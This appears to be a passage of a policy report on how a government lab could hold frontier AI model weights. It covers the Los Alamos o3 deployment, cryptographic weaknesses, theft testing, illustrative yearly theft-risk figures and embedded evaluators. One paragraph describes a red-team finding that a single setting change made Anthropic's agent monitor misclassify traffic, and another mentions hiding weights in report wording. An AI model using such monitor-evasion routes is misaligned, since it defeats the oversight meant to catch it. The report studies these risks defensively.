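Venado was unclassified at first, and scientists used o3 on it for general research. Keating says the computer moved to a secure network in August 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August only that it had moved "earlier this year". If Keating's date is right, the weights spent about three months on a less protected system, although he reports that the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet.

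The move interrupted several research projects on the machine. The laboratory planned two more supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research and one for less-secret science. A safety lab could avoid the same disruption by buying separate machines for its open and secret work from the start.

It is less clear who controls the weights than how they arrived. The computer belongs to a government laboratory that a contractor, Triad National Security, manages for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI said Microsoft would take part in the installation. It also promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security and advice from OpenAI researchers with clearances. This suggests OpenAI kept some influence over how the laboratories use the model. But OpenAI, Los Alamos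 and NNSA (2025) did not specify in their announcements who holds the encryption keys, who may read or alter the weights, or who must destroy the copy when the agreement ends.

Whoever administers the computer can probably reach the weights, whatever the contract says about ownership. A lab that borrows weights should settle ownership and administrative access in writing before delivery. It should also settle who investigates a suspected theft, because the company and the government may each prefer to keep a theft quiet.

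The Los Alamos deployment shows that a government can receive a leading company's weights and start using them within months. It is weaker evidence about a safety lab, because scientists at three weapons laboratories use o3 much as the public uses a chatbot, by typing questions at their desks, and nobody has announced that they inspect its internals. No theft has come to light, but that means little after only 19 months, since the CIA and the NSA were slow to discover their own thefts. Spies also have less reason to steal o3 as time passes, because free models have probably overtaken it.

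The laboratory keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tape, away from any accessible network. A safety lab could store old and altered versions of its models the same way, so that an intruder on the network would find only the versions in use.

### Encrypted copies after December 2026

Weights carried on a drive or stored on a backup tape depend heavily on encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to switch to those standards in several years but now plan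 to do so in the first half of 2027.

They did not discuss stored copies of weights, but the consequences for those copies depend on how a lab encrypts them. Usually a fast cipher scrambles the file with a secret key, and a slower method, public-key cryptography, protects that key on its way to the recipient. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said after a briefing that people should assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common public-key methods. If he is right, a spy who copied both the scrambled file and its protected key might eventually open the file. A drive would not have this weakness if someone carried its key separately by hand.

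The NSA warns that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" in the hope of reading it one day (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Re-encrypting the lab's own copy does not protect a copy that a spy has already taken.

Model weights lose their value faster than most secrets. A stolen model that a spy decrypts in 2029 will be of little use if better ones are free by then. The exceptions are models trained on classified documents and models whose weights reveal methods that are still secret. A lab should move those to the new encryption standards first and assume that any encrypted copy it has lost will become readable.

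Signed code may be a bigger worry than stored files. Digital signatures also rely on public-key methods, so if the weaknesses extend to the methods a lab uses, an attacker could forge the lab's signature and run a program inside the enclave. The lab could replace its signing software fairly easily, but replacing the keys that manufacturers build into AI chips to verify firmware may mean replacing the chips. The SL5 draft, written nine months before the announcement, sets a minimum grade for encryption devices but does not require post-quantum methods.

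*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency also wants operators to be able to change algorithms quickly rather than rely permanently on one. A lab that is still choosing its hardware can make this a condition of purchase, but a lab that has already bought thousands of chips has less choice, whether a company or a government owns it.

### Testing the defences

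The SL5 draft requires a lab to test whether someone can get the weights out, but lets it decide how often. A good starting point is to have a hired team try to steal a dummy file the same size as the weights. The lab should test each route separately, including the link with capped outgoing data, portable drives, discarded hardware and a bribed employee, because a team that is free to choose will keep using the easiest one. The lab should also try to exceed the cap and measure how much data arrives at the other end, since the hardware may not enforce the configured limit.

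A few failed test attacks are weak evidence of security. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the lab can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 30 failures, the rate could still be as high as 10%, and lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300. Even then, the result applies only to attackers like the testers. No lab can hire 1,000 people with secret techniques for several years, so claims about security against OC5 attackers will always depend on judgement. A state lab could at least borrow testers from its own intelligence agencies.

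Gekker and colleagues found that specialists ranked standards for this kind of high-grade testing second in cost-effectiveness among all AI security work. Several authors, including the lead author, work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests. They disclosed the conflict and had independent reviewers check for its influence. The NSA's half-finished reforms also support the ranking.

With good logs, a lab could tell what intruders took, which OPM could not do with certainty after its breach. The draft calls for tamper-evident logs of the checks that chips run on themselves and their software. In one common design, each entry includes a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored after it. The people who administer the weights should not be able to delete the logs, and another team should receive a copy.

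The simplest log, a count of the bytes leaving the enclave, may also be the most useful. If researchers approved 120 megabytes of results in a day and the meter recorded a gigabyte, the lab would need to explain the other 880 megabytes. A thief taking that much each day would need about 19 months to remove a compressed 500-gigabyte file, so a lab that compared approved and measured traffic every week would have about 80 chances to notice. A thief could instead hide the weights in approved traffic, for example by encoding them in the wording of reports, but that would take even longer.

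Outside inspectors should check all of this. The SL5 draft lets a company's own head of security certify its building, but questions whether such certificates are worth much. A government lab can use cleared government inspectors, but they should not report to the official who runs the research. Inspectors need access to doors, racks, chips and logs, but rarely to the weights. They also need the power to switch a system off, which OPM's inspector general lacked.

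An inspector with only a day at the lab could look for these signs of failure:

- Nobody can produce a complete list of the copies of the weights, including altered versions and backups.
- Exemptions from the signing rule have no end date, or their number grows every month.
- The same two people approve each other's requests within seconds.
- Staff know the dates of the theft tests in advance.
- Racks are open, or a drive is missing from the register.
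- Researchers have moved work to a less protected network because the enclave is too slow.
- A system that failed its last inspection is still running, and no one can name the person who allowed it.

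## Comparing the custody options with numbers

Theft tests and inspections would help a planner estimate the chance that a serious attempt to steal the weights succeeds. A simple formula turns that chance into a yearly risk, which can be compared between a state lab and a company. Nobody has measured the inputs for either, so the attempt counts and success rates below are illustrative. A planner can use them to work out how much better than a company a lab would have to be at protecting the weights, but not to predict whether a lab would be that good.

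### The yearly chance of theft

Suppose a custodian faces *n* serious attempts a year to steal the weights, and each succeeds with probability *s*. Serious attempts are operations at RAND's OC4 grade or above. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one theft in the year is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

A company that faces four theft attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, has an 18.5% chance of losing its weights that year. Suppose a state lab attracts eight attempts, because foreign services try harder once the state owns the weights. The lab is as safe as the company if each attempt has about a 2.5% chance of success. Its yearly risk is 7.7% if that chance is 1%, and 57% if it is 10%.

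The table gives the yearly risk for other combinations. Its last column shows the chance of success per attempt at which a lab's yearly risk would equal the company's.

| Attempts a year | Risk at 1% each | Risk at 2.5% each | Risk at 5% each | Risk at 10% each | Break-even chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 9.6% | 18.5% | 34.4% | 5% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 18.3% | 33.7% | 57.0% | 2.5% |
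| 16 | 14.9% | 33.3% | 56.0% | 81.5% | 1.3% |

When the chances are small, a planner can estimate the total risk by multiplying the number of attempts by each attempt's chance of success. Four attempts against the company at 5% each give a risk of about 20%. The lab faces eight attempts, so to break even, its defences must hold each one to a 2.5% chance, half the company's figure.

By RAND's estimate, a leading cyber power can mount more than eight OC4 operations. If one service aimed 100 of them at a lab and each had a 1% chance of succeeding, it would have a 63% chance of getting the weights.

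A single OC5 campaign could also matter more than all eight OC4 operations. Suppose the lab holds each OC4 operation to a 1% chance of success, but state ownership provokes one OC5 campaign that the company would not have faced. The lab would be less safe than the company if that campaign had more than about a 12% chance of success.

The planner also has to decide before knowing how secure the lab will be. Suppose the lab will be either strong, with a 1% chance that each theft attempt succeeds, or weak, with a 10% chance. A strong lab would be about 11 percentage points safer than the company, but a weak one would be 38 points worse. The planner should therefore prefer the lab only if at least 78% sure that it will be strong. The record of civilian agencies does not support that much confidence in a lab run like an ordinary civilian agency.

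### What an extra copy does

These comparisons assume that the lab's model replaces the company's. If the lab instead holds a second copy of the same model, the chance that the lab, the company or both lose it is about 24.8%, more than six percentage points above the company's risk alone.

The total risk falls only if the lab's existence makes the company safer. To offset the lab's added risk, the company would have to cut its chance of theft per attempt from 5% to about 3.1%. A government could make that improvement a condition of the deal, or pay for it.

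The lab might also draw some attacks away from the company, though a foreign service has little reason to switch from an easy target to a hard one that holds the same file. If two of the eight attempts on the lab would otherwise have been made on the company, the total risk would be 16.7%, slightly below the company's risk alone.

### When the risks are linked

The 24.8% figure is correct only if the two risks are independent. They would not be independent if the company and the lab bought the same servers, used the same software supplier or relied on the same engineers.

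Suppose that, on top of the other risks, there is a 5% chance each year that attackers find a flaw in a shared product that lets them into both the company and the lab. The company's risk rises from 18.5% to 22.6% and the lab's from 7.7% to 12.3%, so the lab loses part of its advantage. The chance that at least one of them loses the model becomes 28.6%. Treating the two new risks as independent would give 32.2%, which is too high because it counts the shared flaw twice.

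Shared staff link the two copies in a different way. If a company engineer maintains the lab's copy, a spy who recruits that engineer may learn how to get into both the company and the lab. A theft from one then makes a theft from the other more likely. A second theft of the same model by the same intelligence service does little extra harm, but a second service could also obtain the engineer's knowledge.

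Attempts on a single site can be linked too. Eight operations that depend on the same flaw will tend to succeed or fail together, so they amount to fewer than eight separate chances. But the attacker may learn enough from a failed operation to improve the next one.

### When the models differ

The chance of theft is a good measure of harm only when every holder has the same model. Otherwise, the comparison has to weight each theft by the damage it would do. If losing the company's model counts as 100 units of harm, the company's expected harm is 18.5 units a year.

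| What the lab holds | Harm if stolen | Expected harm from company and lab together |
|---|---|---|
| The same model as the company | 100, counted once | 24.8 |
| An older or weaker model | 20 | 20.1 |
| A more dangerous model, such as one trained on classified documents | 300 | 41.7 |

These figures keep the lab's risk at 7.7% throughout. A more dangerous model would attract more serious attempts than a weaker one, so the actual gap between the last two rows would be wider.

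The harm from a theft also depends on the model's age. If free models catch up after six months, only thefts in those six months do much harm. Counting only the attempts in that period halves their number, which cuts the company's risk to 9.8% and the lab's to 3.9%. A lab could lower its risk further by receiving each model several months after the company finished it, but its researchers would then be studying dangers the public had already faced.

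### Four arrangements

A government that wants to study frontier models can train its own, hold a copy of a company's model, send researchers to work inside a company, or help companies protect their weights. The table compares these options using the same illustrative inputs.

| Arrangement | Assumption | Yearly chance that a thief gets the model |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone | Four attempts at 5% | 18.5% |
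| The state's own model replaces the company's | Eight attempts at 1% | 7.7% |
| The state holds a copy of the company's model | The company and lab above, with independent risks | 24.8% |
| State researchers work inside the company | Six extra people, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of stealing the weights | 19.0% |
| The state helps the company | Four attempts at 2.5% | 9.6% |

The 7.7% for a state model would be 57% if the lab's security turned out to be weak. The 7.7% also depends on the company no longer holding a comparable model.

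### If the state trains its own model

The result here depends on the model's lead over free alternatives, which determines both how hard spies try and what they gain. If the lead is large enough to attract OC5 campaigns, even a good record against ordinary attacks gives little reassurance.

Comparing the finished model with the best free one would show how large its lead is. If the lead is large, the next step is to ask for the results of theft tests. To be 95% confident that attackers like the testers have less than a 2.5% chance of success per attempt, the lab would have to defeat about 120 attempts in a row. If it could not, the case for moving the model from the company would depend on trust in the lab's managers.

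### If the state holds a copy

When a company keeps its model and gives a government lab a copy, the overall risk of theft rises by the chance that the lab's copy is stolen, excluding cases in which the company would have lost the model anyway. OpenAI's delivery of its weights to Los Alamos showed that the transfer is practical, but nobody has published test results from which to estimate the lab's chance of theft.

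Repeated failures by testers hired to try to steal the weights would justify a lower estimate. So would evidence that the agreement had led the company to improve its own security, which could make the total risk smaller than before. If an inspection found unlisted copies or a second connection to the outside, the estimate should go up.

A lab can also lower the risk by holding the copy for less time. If the eight attempts were spread evenly over the year, a copy held for 30 days would face less than one on average. The risk would be about 0.7% for the strong lab and 6.7% for the weak one. These are minimum figures, because spies who know the weights are coming can break in beforehand, wait, and copy the file within hours if the lab does not cap outgoing data.

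### Does US pre-release testing hand over weights?

The 30-day case resembles an existing programme. Executive Order 14409, which the Trump administration issued in June 2026, set up classified testing of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government asks participating developers to make the most capable models available to it for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The programme is voluntary, and the director of the NSA both sets the standards and decides which models meet them.

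A company could make a model available by delivering the weights or by letting officials use it on the company's own servers. The public evidence suggests the second but does not settle the matter. The White House finished the detailed rules in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the rules cover as unknown to the public.

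DiMolfetta reported in August that the NSA wants access to "all" AI models (*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). CISA received access to an early version of Mythos in June, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

The NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos during that month's dispute over Anthropic's models. It was probably relying on Anthropic's servers, because an agency with the weights on its own machines could, at least technically, have kept running them. The White House had not yet finished the testing rules, which might have changed the arrangement.

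The programme therefore does not prove that the government can protect frontier weights. If the rules turn out to require delivery of the weights, the government already holds temporary extra copies, and the calculation for a copy applies to each of them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding federally funded research centres as outside assessors. They could work through a connection to the company, but each centre that received the weights would be another place to steal them from.

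### If researchers work inside the company

A government could also send its researchers to work at the company that holds the weights. In 2026 the leading American developers began admitting independent evaluators to their offices. None of them works for the government, but the terms of their access show what a company may accept.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was getting "employee-like access". The six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, although it can require some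 redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The four differ in what they may examine and for how long.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Work | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | May collect answers from versions saved during that run, and sees monitoring records |
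| Apollo Research | Checks whether models work against their developers' intentions | Six people for four months; selected models and training data |
| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI's devices; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire | Studies the models' internals | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

The details for METR and Goodfire come from OpenAI's announcement, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. The details for Apollo come partly from *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026).

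METR's work at OpenAI does not require a copy of the weights, because the team can query saved versions of the model on the company's machines. Goodfire's work is more relevant to a safety lab, since studying a model's internals is the main reason a lab would want its own copy of the weights. If Goodfire can do that work well inside OpenAI, a state could do some white-box research without creating a second copy. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI, so it may be better evidence of what is technically possible than of independence.

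*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that hosting evaluators on site is also the safer way to give outsiders deep access. Remote evaluators often need login credentials that work over the internet. A spy who steals credentials that allow access to a model's internals might be able to take the weights. On site, the company can require its own devices, escort visitors, record what they do and cancel their access at once.

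Visitors may still pick up research ideas unrelated to their task from an overheard conversation or a screen in the next room. Charnock and colleagues suggest separating evaluators from unrelated work and making them wait before they can join a competitor. American law already bars certain senior bank examiners, for a year, from taking paid work with a bank they have supervised.

In the illustrative calculation, six extra people add about half a percentage point to the company's risk, while a copy at the strong lab adds more than six percentage points. About 80 such people would add as much risk as the copy. The assumed risk of 0.1% per person comes from the earlier example of staff who can reach the weights, and is probably too high for someone who can only query a model on a company laptop.

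Evaluators can also find weaknesses. If the six helped the company lower its chance per attempt from 5% to just under 4.9%, they would cancel out the risk they brought. Some evidence suggests they could. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's traffic, making the monitors much less likely to check it. That exercise did not test how well Anthropic guards its weights, and OpenAI's first assessments do not focus on weight security either, though the paper suggests that later ones could include it.

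### What the researchers give up

Working inside a company reduces an assessor's independence more than it reduces security. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

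Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance.

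Broader access does not guarantee that the public learns more. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from other developers.

A government would be in a stronger position than a nonprofit because it could require access by law, as it does for bank examiners, and officials with security clearances could read the evidence that a company kept out of a public report. It would still depend on the company's computers and cooperation during the work, and it could not keep studying a model that the company had deleted.

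The comparison depends most on the chance that an embedded researcher steals the weights or lets a spy reach them. That chance depends mainly on whether the researcher's tools can read the weight file. Having trusted evaluators try to copy a dummy file from their company laptops would give a better estimate of it than reading the contract. A government would have a stronger case for keeping its own copy if companies refused the access its research needed or embedded teams repeatedly failed to finish important work.

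### If the state helps companies secure their weights

Help for companies lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds without adding another copy of the weights. If it halved that chance from 5% to 2.5%, the company's yearly risk would fall from 18.5% to 9.6%. To match the strong state lab's yearly risk of 7.7%, the company would have to lower the chance per attempt to about 2%, while the lab needs 1% because it faces twice as many attempts.

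The advantage grows when several companies hold similar models. Suppose there are three, each facing four theft attempts with a 5% chance of success per attempt, and a spy needs only one of the models. The chance of at least one theft is 46%. If the strong state lab replaces one of the companies, the chance falls to about 39%. If help instead halves the chance of success per attempt at all three companies, it falls to 26%.

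A national project that replaced all three could lower the risk further. If it faced the same 12 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, its risk would be 11.4%. But that assumes the merger provokes no additional attacks.

Halving the companies' risk would be difficult, since Thiergart estimates that most were only approaching SL3 in 2025. Forethought thinks companies might meet even a very high government standard at their own expense, because they have so much money at stake. It adds that research breakthroughs could make strong security cheaper, which would help several separate developers more than one well-funded project.

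Companies would still serve customers, so they would remain exposed to distillation and could not strictly cap all outgoing data. Government testers would also accumulate lists of several companies' weaknesses, so the agency should store each company's list separately and delete it once it is out of date.

Helping the company with security does not give the government research access, but the government could also embed researchers there. With the company's risk at 2.5% per attempt and six embedded researchers, the yearly risk is about 10.2%. With the same help and a copy at the strong lab instead of embedded researchers, the yearly risk is 16.6%.

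Whether this works depends on how far the help lowers the companies' chance of losing the weights in each attempt, which is hard to measure directly. Testers would need roughly 900 attempts before the help and 900 after it to reliably detect a fall from 5% to 2.5%. Measuring each stage of a theft separately would be much faster. Suppose half of all attempts get into the network, 40% of those reach the weights, and a quarter of those get the file out unnoticed. Multiplying the three gives 5%. If better logins halved the first figure, the overall chance would halve too, and testers could detect the change with about 60 tests of that stage before it and 60 after.
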